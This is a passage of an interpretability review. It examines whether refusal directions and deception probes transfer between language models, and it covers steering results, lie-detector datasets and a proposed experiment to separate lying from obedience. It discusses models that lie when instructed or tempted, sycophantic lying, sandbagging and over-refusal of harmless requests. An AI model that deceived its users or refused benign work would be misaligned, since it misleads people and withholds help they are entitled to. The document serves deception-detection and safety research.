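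The directions had similar effects despite their different angles. Half of the test prompts were ones the model already refused, and half were ones it answered. Steering along almost any of the 11 directions raised refusals from 50% to over 90%, for harmful and benign prompts alike. All directions must look the same near 100%, but Joad and colleagues also found that the refusal rates for harmful and benign prompts rose together at lower steering strengths. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which raised refusals to above 90% in Gemma and about 70% in Llama but left Qwen at about 50%.

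The directions differed in the style of response they produced. The direction for incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality. Joad and colleagues used SAEs for Gemma and Llama and found a core of latents common to all 11 kinds, along with a long tail of latents specific to one or a few. The copyright-refusal latent that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in GPT-OSS-20B may belong to such a tail.

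A common test of steering transfer is whether a direction from model A makes model B refuse more. A positive result doesn't show which of B's refusal directions A's direction corresponds to, because nearly all of them have that effect. Comparing the style of the refusals would help to tell the directions apart.

How similar the different kinds of refusal are to each other also varies between models. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared the directions for refusals of harmful requests and for over-refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.90 in Gemma 3 but 0.67 in a Llama model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) examined 213 matched sets of prompts in six models. At every layer, activations for knowledge-based and safety-based refusals were less alike than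 activations for the matching control prompts.

Even for one kind of refusal, different extraction methods find different directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used six methods to extract a direction for refusing questions about events after a model's training data ends. The candidates fell into two families, one derived from differences in activations and one from effects on the output. Cosine similarities were 0.33–0.64 within a family and 0.09–0.27 between families. One probe separated refusals from wrong answers as well as any candidate but had the least effect on behaviour.

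### Recognising harm and refusing

In the standard contrast set, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so the mean difference could track harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both.

Several studies suggest that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that a direction for harmfulness was strongest in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grew in the late layers. The cosine between them was at most 0.10 at every layer. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found that amplifying the direction that best detected harmful requests did not control refusal, though amplifying a mean-difference direction did.

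The measured separation between harmfulness and refusal depends on the method. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in GPT-OSS-20B between the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later position. When both directions came from the end of the instruction and from overlapping prompts, the cosine was 0.977. A team that finds harmfulness and refusal to be the same in a new model should first check whether it derived both directions from overlapping prompts.

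If recognising harm is a separate step from refusing, models can also differ in how they get from one to the other. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with pairs of similar requests that call for opposite moral judgements, swapping part of one request's activation for the other's. The first swap was along a single direction for harm, and later swaps added more and more directions that represent moral content in general. The figures below show how much of a full swap's effect each partial swap reproduced.

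| Model | Effect on refusal, harm direction only | Effect on refusal, broad moral content | Effect on moral judgement, broad moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% | 79% |

OLMo's refusals seem to depend on a narrow sense of harm, although the model represents much more about right and wrong. Llama's refusals seem to draw on its full representation of right and wrong. A Qwen model fell in between, with too few pairs to tell which pattern it follows. The evidence is thin. The OLMo result rests on 42 pairs, one interval for the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero, and the Llama result depends on a choice of layer. If the difference is real, OLMo and Llama could agree on obvious cases but disagree on requests that are wrong without being plainly harmful.

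Daniel and Andy, in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, studied the earlier step in Gemma 2 2B. The model normally answers a request for a strategy for hugging a person, but when they amplified an early latent for sexual content, it refused and cited sexually explicit content. Amplifying a latent for infectious disease had a similar effect on a question about a laboratory experiment with bacteria. These results fit a three-stage account in which early layers assess the request, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers turn it into a refusal. Showing that two models share this mechanism would require matching all three stages, and Daniel and Andy studied only the first, using three handwritten prompts in one model.

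### What a transferred harm probe establishes

Alpman and Altun found that probes for harmful requests transfer well between ordinary chat models. Bosco and Srinivasan extended the test across architectures by transferring a probe from Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, to Falcon-Mamba-7B, a Mamba model. On a held-out category of request, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own probe. In a related test, a map fitted on mismatched prompts gave 0.33.

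If harm and refusal are separate, a result like this supports reusing a monitor for harmful requests. It does not show whether the second model will refuse those requests, or whether its refusals depend on the feature the probe reads.

Scores from different models can also agree almost perfectly for a trivial reason. When Chang and colleagues extracted a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, scores from different pretraining runs correlated at about 0.99 for 21 of 25 collections of training data. But in 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of that last token explained 97–99% of the variation in the scores. Of the harmful instructions used to extract the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. The correlation therefore mainly reflected how the instructions ended. Among prompts with the same last token, it fell to 0.74 in those 21 collections. Bosco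 and Srinivasan guarded against this kind of error by using harmful and harmless prompts that matched in length and wording. A probe given only surface properties scored 0.54 on them, close to guessing.

### Refusal before and after chat training

Two fine-tunes can inherit refusal from a shared pretrained checkpoint only to the extent that refusal was present before chat training. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that chat training mostly puts old features to new uses. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B before chat training, then applied it to the chat version. For each version, they picked the 64 latents that harmful instructions activated most relative to harmless ones, and only five latents were in both sets.

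They then tried to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction from each set. The set chosen from the chat model reached a cosine of 0.51 with the real direction, and the other set reached 0.34. Adding the first reconstruction made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, while adding the second did so less than 5% of the time. Latents that existed before chat training therefore seem to help control refusal after it. But the better reconstruction accounts for only 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length, leaving most of it unexplained. The study of refusal also covers only one model.

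Reblitz-Richardson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OLMo-3. The mean difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the refusal direction after chat training. Both directions were highly reliable, so noise does not explain the low cosine. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the base model's direction settled into its final form without moving closer to the later refusal direction.

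The two findings are compatible if chat training combines existing features into a sum that points in a new direction. Running both analyses on the same model would give a decisive comparison.

Chang and colleagues found that models that shared a pretraining run but went through safety training separately had refusal directions with an average cosine of 0.947, with no map between them. For models from different runs, the average was −0.02. The base model therefore seems to determine where safety training will put a refusal direction, even if it hardly has one itself. But all the models in this comparison learned from the same safety examples, and other examples might produce a different direction. Similar refusal directions within a lineage are therefore good evidence that the models share a starting point, but weak evidence that the starting point already had the feature.

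### Carrying the refusal direction between models

Models trained identically except for their seed provide the easiest test of whether refusal features match across separate pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues used a Procrustes map to transfer each refusal direction to a model from another run. On average, the transferred direction had 90% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. The effect fell to 4% when the map was fitted on mismatched prompts, and to almost nothing without a map.

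Under the thresholds from the previous section, eight of the twelve transfers pass, one fails and three are undecided. This is a strong result for steering, but similarity of direction did not predict the size of the effect. Some transferred directions with a cosine of about 0.5 to the receiving model's nearest candidate had 90–120% of the native effect, while others above 0.9 had only 59–79%. The researchers conclude that the direction is "transportable by a rotation, but not shown to be the target's own".

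About half of the anchor activations used to fit the map came from chat-format tokens that are the same in every prompt. Without these tokens, the cosine between transferred and native directions fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 for the models from one run. The anchors also included equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions, which can help create the match being tested.

Agreement on individual prompts was lower than expected from the steering results. At one layer and position, refusal scores correlated at 0.93–0.98 between models from the same run but only 0.42–0.67 between runs. At a later layer, the correlation between runs was mostly 0.73–0.80. To test whether these differences matter, Chang and colleagues set one model's refusal score on each prompt to that of a model from another run. Different runs agree less on which prompts to refuse than copies of one run do, and this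 change closed about half of that gap. Assigning the scores to the wrong prompts reduced agreement. The scores thus play a similar role in both models, but much of the difference in behaviour has other causes.

Bosco and Srinivasan report that refusal directions also transfer between architectures. In six comparisons, the transferred direction had about as much effect as the receiving model's own, and a random one had far less. Their control is less strict than it could be because they removed from each random direction any overlap with the receiving model's refusal direction, which would hide any tendency of the map to push every direction towards refusal. Transfer to a third architecture, RWKV-6, was weaker.

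### Refusal across languages

Comparing languages within one model needs no map. Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2025) found nearly parallel refusal directions across languages, with near-perfect transfer between languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the comparison to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model complied with 5% of harmful test prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

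The Belarusian direction was close to the English one and had similar effects. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly at right angles to the English one at the layer used for extraction, yet adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. A low cosine between two languages' directions therefore did not mean that one language's direction would fail in the other. Bashkir's direction resembled the English one more at later layers, and Tajik's at earlier ones, so comparing a single layer missed some of the similarity.

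The reverse transfers are harder to interpret. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably control refusal in any language. To allow for different starting points, the paper divides each change in compliance by the largest change possible. Compliance with Bashkir requests could rise by at most 12 percentage points, so small changes produce extreme scores. Intervening with Bashkir's own direction gave −1.30 because the model refused more afterwards. The Tajik direction did have an effect where compliance had more room to rise. By the same formula, it scored 0.30 on English requests and 0.63 on Belarusian ones, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that it has little or no effect. Comparing these results with those from a random direction would show how much of the effect is specific to refusal.

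Failed extraction is a more likely explanation than a missing feature. A model that complies with about 90% of harmful requests in a language provides few refusals from which to extract a direction. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped heavily. Under the procedure, a failed transfer from these languages counts as "not testable". *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggests another reason for caution. The model it examined recognised harm similarly across English and several Indian languages but refused unevenly, so two languages could share the recognition of harm without sharing the step from recognition to refusal.

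### Verdicts

The verdicts below concern chat models from different companies, with exceptions for more closely related models. "A refusal direction" describes the evidence better than "the refusal direction" because a model has several refusal directions, and steering tests have not established which of them corresponds to which in another model.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the same texts | Not testable: no adequate evidence | The text-by-text comparisons cover only models with the same training recipe, and even those agree imperfectly between runs |
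| Same relations to other features | Not testable: no adequate evidence | The angle between refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal varies by model, and a comparison with shuffled features is missing |
| Readable by a transferred probe | Same type for recognising harm in the tested pairs; no adequate evidence for refusal itself | Harm probes transfer well, but models refuse different requests |
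| Same effect under steering | Same family only | Transferred directions often raise or lower refusals about as much as native ones, but so do several distinct directions within one model |
| Same mechanism | Not testable: no adequate evidence | Small experiments suggest that refusal depends on different information in OLMo and Llama |
| Common ancestor | No for unrelated models; not established for fine-tunes of one checkpoint | Fine-tunes share coordinates, but their refusal direction may be mostly new after chat training |

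## Worked case: deception

A refusal is usually recognizable from the reply, but a lie can look exactly like an honest answer. A false reply is a lie only if the model believes something else, and nobody can observe a belief directly. This makes fixing the claim, the first step of the procedure, harder for deception than for refusal. Researchers also use the word "deception" for at least four different properties of a reply, which adds to the difficulty.

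### What deception datasets measure

Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is false. If the model answers "Canberra" whenever it has no reason to lie, the statement also contradicts what it believes. A user may have told it to lie, or it may be misleading the user on its own initiative, perhaps to win a game. A statement can have some of these properties without the others. A model that never learned the right answer may believe the false statement it makes, and a model selling a faulty product can mislead a buyer using only true statements.

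Belief is the hardest of the four to establish. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asks each question five times under a neutral prompt and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. This is reasonable for simple facts, but less so for models fine-tuned to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender may have learned the denial as a reflex. One published model, trained to treat every user as female, still assumed that the user was male 23% of the time. Proving that a model has a hidden belief is also a form of lie detection, so a test set can include only lies that some method already detects. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai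 and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks the confidently labelled examples it needs.

Researchers can label the same reply differently even when they agree on all the facts. Suppose a prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the model makes a true statement. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) counts this as a lie because the user expects a falsehood. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the statement is honest because it matches what the model says by default.

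The table shows which property separates the two classes in some commonly used datasets.

| Dataset | How the two classes differ | Property measured |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements (FLEED) | The statement is true or false | Falsity |
| Supported and hallucinated answers (HaluEval) | The answer fits a supplied text or contradicts it | Falsity relative to that text |
| Facts after an honest or a dishonest prompt | Only the prompt differs | Instruction to lie |
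| Instructed deception (Liars' Bench) | The model answers correctly, or obeys an instruction to lie about something it knows | Belief and instruction together |
| Known facts (MASK) | The model keeps to its belief or contradicts it under pressure | Belief, with the pressure written into the prompt |
| Knowledge reports (Liars' Bench) | The model reports honestly, or denies knowing a hazardous answer that it knows | Belief, with possible harm as the pressure |
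| Sycophantic lying | The model keeps its earlier answer or switches to the user's | Belief and initiative |
| Scenarios with an incentive to deceive | A judge model rates the reply as honest or misleading | Initiative |

Some entries are open to doubt. In the sycophancy data, for instance, the user claims to be an expert, so a model that switches its answer may have changed its belief. In the incentive scenarios, the deception is not fully spontaneous because the prompt supplies the motive. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies deception on ordinary prompts that give the model no hidden objective.

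### The standard deception probe

Most deception probes follow a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the researcher places the same statement after two prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing the same. The researcher cuts the statement off before it becomes true or false, for example after "The blue whale is the", and trains a logistic probe to identify which prompt preceded it.

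The two classes differ only in the instruction, so the probe learns the model's response to being told to deceive. It still reached an AUROC above 0.96 on datasets where models conceal insider trading or deliberately underperform on tests, which suggests that it detects more than the instruction's wording. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but this headline result was too high. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole replies. Correcting this lowered the figure on the role-play dataset to 73.2%.

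Cooney and colleagues also trained this kind of probe separately on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When prompts induced the lies, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies) was 0.84. As with refusal, a training method that works in many models doesn't show that the resulting directions correspond. The median fell to 0.52, close to guessing, on models fine-tuned to lie, whose hidden beliefs the researchers had checked in the models' written reasoning.

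### Evidence for a shared feature

The broadest comparison is *Interpretability of LLM Deception* (2024), which tested 20 chat models from the Llama, Gemma, Yi and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, by instructing them to lie about facts they knew. It reports the same three stages in every family. A blog post on the same work, *iterative refinement stages of lying in llms*, describes the stages for Llama-2-7b. First, activations for honest and lying prompts separate at around layer 8. Next, activations for true and false statements separate at around layer 13. The direction from true to false statements then turns until it points in opposite ways under the two prompts. In a small Qwen model that did not lie when told to, the directions under the two prompts stayed nearly parallel. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) had already reported such a reversal, with some probes trained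 under one prompt falling to 10% accuracy under the other.

The reversal in the third and last stage partly restates the behaviour. The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers "true" or "false". A lying model gives the opposite answer from an honest one, so its late layers have to represent the opposite answer. A better sign of a common mechanism is that, in all the models tested, steering reduced lying only when applied to layers in this stage. But the researchers did not map a direction from one model to another, so the study can't show that the models' features correspond.

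Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, transferred probes between Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). Nyoma used relative representations with 48 neutral anchor prompts, then trained probes on honest answers and lies about 24 facts. When tested on the other model families, the probes had AUROCs of 0.87–0.98, averaging 0.933. The average fell to 0.821 when the kind of lie also changed, from role-play to a bluffing game or the reverse.

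These results are promising, but the honest prompts were short questions and the lying prompts were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to equalize the lengths. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 stayed high, at 0.87–0.90, but transfer involving Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe still distinguished the two kinds of prompt but labeled them backwards. The filler also changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, and Nyoma leaves open whether equalizing the lengths or the filler itself caused the collapse. Honest prompts that are naturally as long as the lying ones would be a better control.

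Instructions are another confound besides length, because every lie followed one. Even in the bluffing game, where the model invented its own falsehood, the prompt included an instruction to make the user believe something false. A probe that detects instructions to give a falsehood could therefore transfer just as well. Steering gave no support for a shared cause of lying. In Qwen, adding the direction never turned any of eight honest answers into a plausible lie, and subtracting it never made any of eight lies truthful.

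### Evidence for several features

Even one model may not have a single deception feature. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe in Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.374 on MASK's known facts to 0.984 on the Convincing Game, in which the model tries to convince a user of something false. They also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' scores, and 71.0% when they repeated the analysis in Llama 3.3 70B.

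A score of 0.374 is below chance, and one example suggests why. The prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about software faults as deceptive. The probe may have been detecting a departure from the assigned role. Von Klinski and colleagues tested for this kind of confusion with sums such as 7 + 6, asking for the answer in square brackets. They compared a correct answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". In a second test, truth conflicted with the likelihood of the text, and in a third, with the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight published probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

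Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous and that each threat needs its own probe. Choosing the best of their deception prompts for each dataset raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, though they chose them after seeing the results. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721. Two other results weaken the case for many distinct features. When they built a test set for each of 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three on only half of these sets. The scores from probes for six of the kinds, including evasion, forgery and white lies, also correlated at 0.85 on average.

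Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions coexist. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes for factual, logical and three other kinds of truth transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying and on statements by a model pretending to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists.

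But a pooled probe can succeed without any common feature. Suppose sycophantic lies raise only the first coordinate of an activation from 0 to 1, and strategic lies raise only the second. The direction (1, 1) then gives both kinds of lie a score of 1 and honest replies a score of 0, even though the two kinds share no feature. Steering is a useful check for a common feature. Ying and colleagues found that steering with their specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering with the general one made it slightly worse.

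A failed transfer doesn't prove that the features differ either. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted probes in Llama-3.1-8B to a few of the main directions of variation. With the right directions, the probes transferred to new kinds of deception almost as well as probes trained directly on those kinds. The unrestricted probes had apparently relied on superficial patterns in their training data.

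Labels on SAE latents are also unreliable. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that latents automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active while models lied strategically, and that steering more than 100 of them did not prevent the lying.

### Spontaneous and instructed deception

The most important distinction for safety is between instructed and spontaneous lying, since a deployed model that deceives its user usually hasn't been told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The spontaneous scenarios gave the model a fact and an incentive to hide it. Luikham extracted separate directions from the reply for fabrication (inventing something false) and omission. The spontaneous and instructed directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011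 by chance.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round. A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Probes trained on instructed deception failed to distinguish the kinds of spontaneous deception, correctly identifying only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

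Steering mostly showed the opposite asymmetry. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score in the spontaneous scenarios from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it to 46. For omission, the spontaneous direction had the stronger effect. The most effective steering directions came from the end of the prompt, where the cosine between the spontaneous and instructed directions was 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Dissimilar directions therefore had similar effects, as with refusals in different languages.

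These results suggest partial sharing within one model. The probe results may be too optimistic, because Luikham's scenarios were artificial and deception in them may have been easy to recognise. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compared each deceptive reply with a truthful reply to the same prompt. The detector ranked the deceptive reply higher in 90–100% of pairs when the deception was instructed, but in only 53–72% when it was spontaneous. At its working threshold, it flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter model. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle.

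### Truthfulness within and across lineages

If models inherit deception features from a pretrained checkpoint, those features should match better within a lineage than between lineages. The closest evidence concerns truthfulness. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each attention head to tell answers that fit a supplied text or image from answers that don't, and called the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score. These scores correlated at 0.77–0.98 between a base model and its descendants, but at 0.10 between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B. Rotating Vicuna's probes to fit Mistral's raised that correlation only to 0.31.

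The low figure is weak evidence against sharing. Choi and colleagues compared heads by position, so the fifth head of Vicuna's tenth layer had to match the fifth head of Mistral's tenth layer. There is no reason to expect the same function to be in the same place in separately trained models. The rotation changed the coordinates within heads but kept this pairing, so 0.31 could be too low. It could also be too high, because they fitted the rotation to Mistral's own probes, and the fitting can create some agreement. Repeating the calculation with shuffled heads would show how much agreement comes from the fitting.

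A Truth Score measures whether a head reflects the supplied evidence. A model that misreads a document has a grounding problem but isn't lying, so even a perfect correlation would not be a test of deception.

Even chat models trained from the same checkpoint could differ in how sycophantic lying relates to other falsehoods. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the chat version, which suggests that chat training can change this relation.

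### Models that lie about different things

Labels for lying, like those for sycophancy, depend on the model as well as the text. The same false sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. An incentive that makes one model lie also may not make another lie.

Two models may lie in different scenarios, which can defeat the test for activation agreement even when their features are identical. Suppose each model has a latent that is active exactly when that model lies. In 100 scenarios, model A lies in 60, model B in 30, and both in 20. The correlation between the two latents is then only 0.09, although each detects its own model's lies perfectly. Transferring a probe raises a related problem, because the same label can cover a different mixture of behaviors in each model. Sadeghi and Becker encountered this with the "unknown" property, whose positive class consisted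 of questions that a model did not answer correctly. Admissions of ignorance made up 92% of that class in Qwen but only 68% in Gemma, and wrong answers made up the rest.

One solution is to keep only scenarios in which both models lie and scenarios in which both are honest. This discards a lot of data. In Nyoma's bluffing game, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lied about 24 of 35 facts, and Phi-3 lied about 11 of them. If their choices were independent, we would expect both to lie about only seven or eight of the same facts. This filtering also leaves out the borderline scenarios, where the models are most likely to differ.

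Existing benchmarks make it difficult to test different models on the same kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) used three extra kinds of lie from Liars' Bench, but had all three only for Llama. It had only the Convincing Game for Gemma, and only the two harm-pressure settings for Mistral and Qwen. An apparent difference between Gemma and Qwen could therefore come entirely from the difference in tasks.

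Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) illustrate in *The Geometry of Lies* how hard such results are to interpret. They had four models play deceptive and honest characters and used the difference in mean activations as each model's deception direction. The average AUROC on each model's own lies was about 0.90 in Llama and Gemma, 0.76 in Mistral and 0.44 in Qwen. Qwen had rarely stayed in character, but its direction still performed poorly after a new prompt fixed this. Qwen may represent deception differently, or its lies may be of a different kind.

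### An experiment to separate lying from obedience

To find out whether models share a deception feature or only a response to instructions to lie, a team needs situations in which the two occur separately. Five would be enough:

| Situation | Instruction to lie | False statement | Attempt to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient lie: the model lies on instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disobedient truth: it gets the same instruction but answers truthfully | Yes | No | No |
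| Tempted lie: it lies because of an incentive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tempted truth: it has the same incentive but answers truthfully | No | No | No |
| Open falsehood: it writes a wrong option for a quiz, as the user asked | No | Yes | No |

The team trains a deception probe in model A on tempted lies and tempted truths, neither of which involves an instruction to lie. It also trains an instruction probe in model A in the standard way, on identical statements after honest and dishonest prompts. It then transfers both probes to model B with a map fitted on neutral texts.

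If the models share a deception feature, the first probe should separate tempted lies from tempted truths in B and give low scores to disobedient truths and open falsehoods. If they share only a response to instructions, the first probe should fail, while the second should give high scores to both obedient lies and disobedient truths. Both probes could also transfer, which would mean the models share two features.

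Models seldom disobey an instruction to lie, so the team would have to write the truthful replies to those prompts itself, as von Klinski and colleagues did for role-play prompts. Also writing some of the truthful replies to prompts that tempt the model to lie would show whether replies score differently when the team writes them instead of the model.

Lies and honest replies also need balanced wording. On the knowledge reports in Liars' Bench, checking only whether Llama's reply denies knowledge detects lies with an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Their three main role-play directions then scored 0.71–0.72 in Llama, below the 97.5th percentile of random directions (0.733). A direction built to detect whether the model knows the answer scored 0.793, but the lies and the honest replies still answered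 different questions. Yes-or-no questions would avoid most of these problems if "yes" were the lie in half of them. A direction should also outscore random directions, because here even 0.7 could be chance.

The team would need about 930 scenarios to find 200 in which two models both lie when tempted, assuming the models lie independently of each other and as often as Qwen and Phi-3 did in the bluffing game. The team should repeat the experiment with a third unrelated model.

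Finally, the team should subtract A's mapped deception direction from B's activations. If the models share a deception feature, this should reduce both tempted and obedient lies, but if the direction represents a response to instructions, it should reduce only obedient lies. Some evidence for the first prediction already exists within one model. When Luikham subtracted the instructed direction in the spontaneous scenarios, 97% of replies that had been fabrications became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. Luikham used few scenarios, and nobody has tried this with a direction from another model.

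### Verdicts

As with refusal, these verdicts concern chat models from different companies unless otherwise noted in the table. The evidence supports narrow phrases such as "a direction for instructed lying in Qwen2.5-1.5B", but not "the deception direction".

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the same texts | Not testable: no adequate evidence | Models lie in different situations, and no study has matched latents on lies that two models have in common |
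| Same relations to other features | Not testable: no adequate evidence | The comparisons are within single models, and chat training changes how sycophantic lying relates to other falsehoods |
| Readable by a transferred probe | Not testable: a control failed | Probes for instructed lies transfer between two small models at equal prompt length, but not to or from Phi-3; nobody has tested uninstructed lies this way |
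| Same effect under steering | Not testable: no adequate evidence | Researchers have steered models with their own deception directions, not with ones from other models |
| Same mechanism | Not testable: no adequate evidence | Twenty models told to lie go through similar stages, but the last stage partly follows from giving the opposite answer |
| Common ancestor | No for unrelated models; not established for fine-tunes of one checkpoint | Fine-tunes inherit heads that check answers against a source, which is not evidence about lying |
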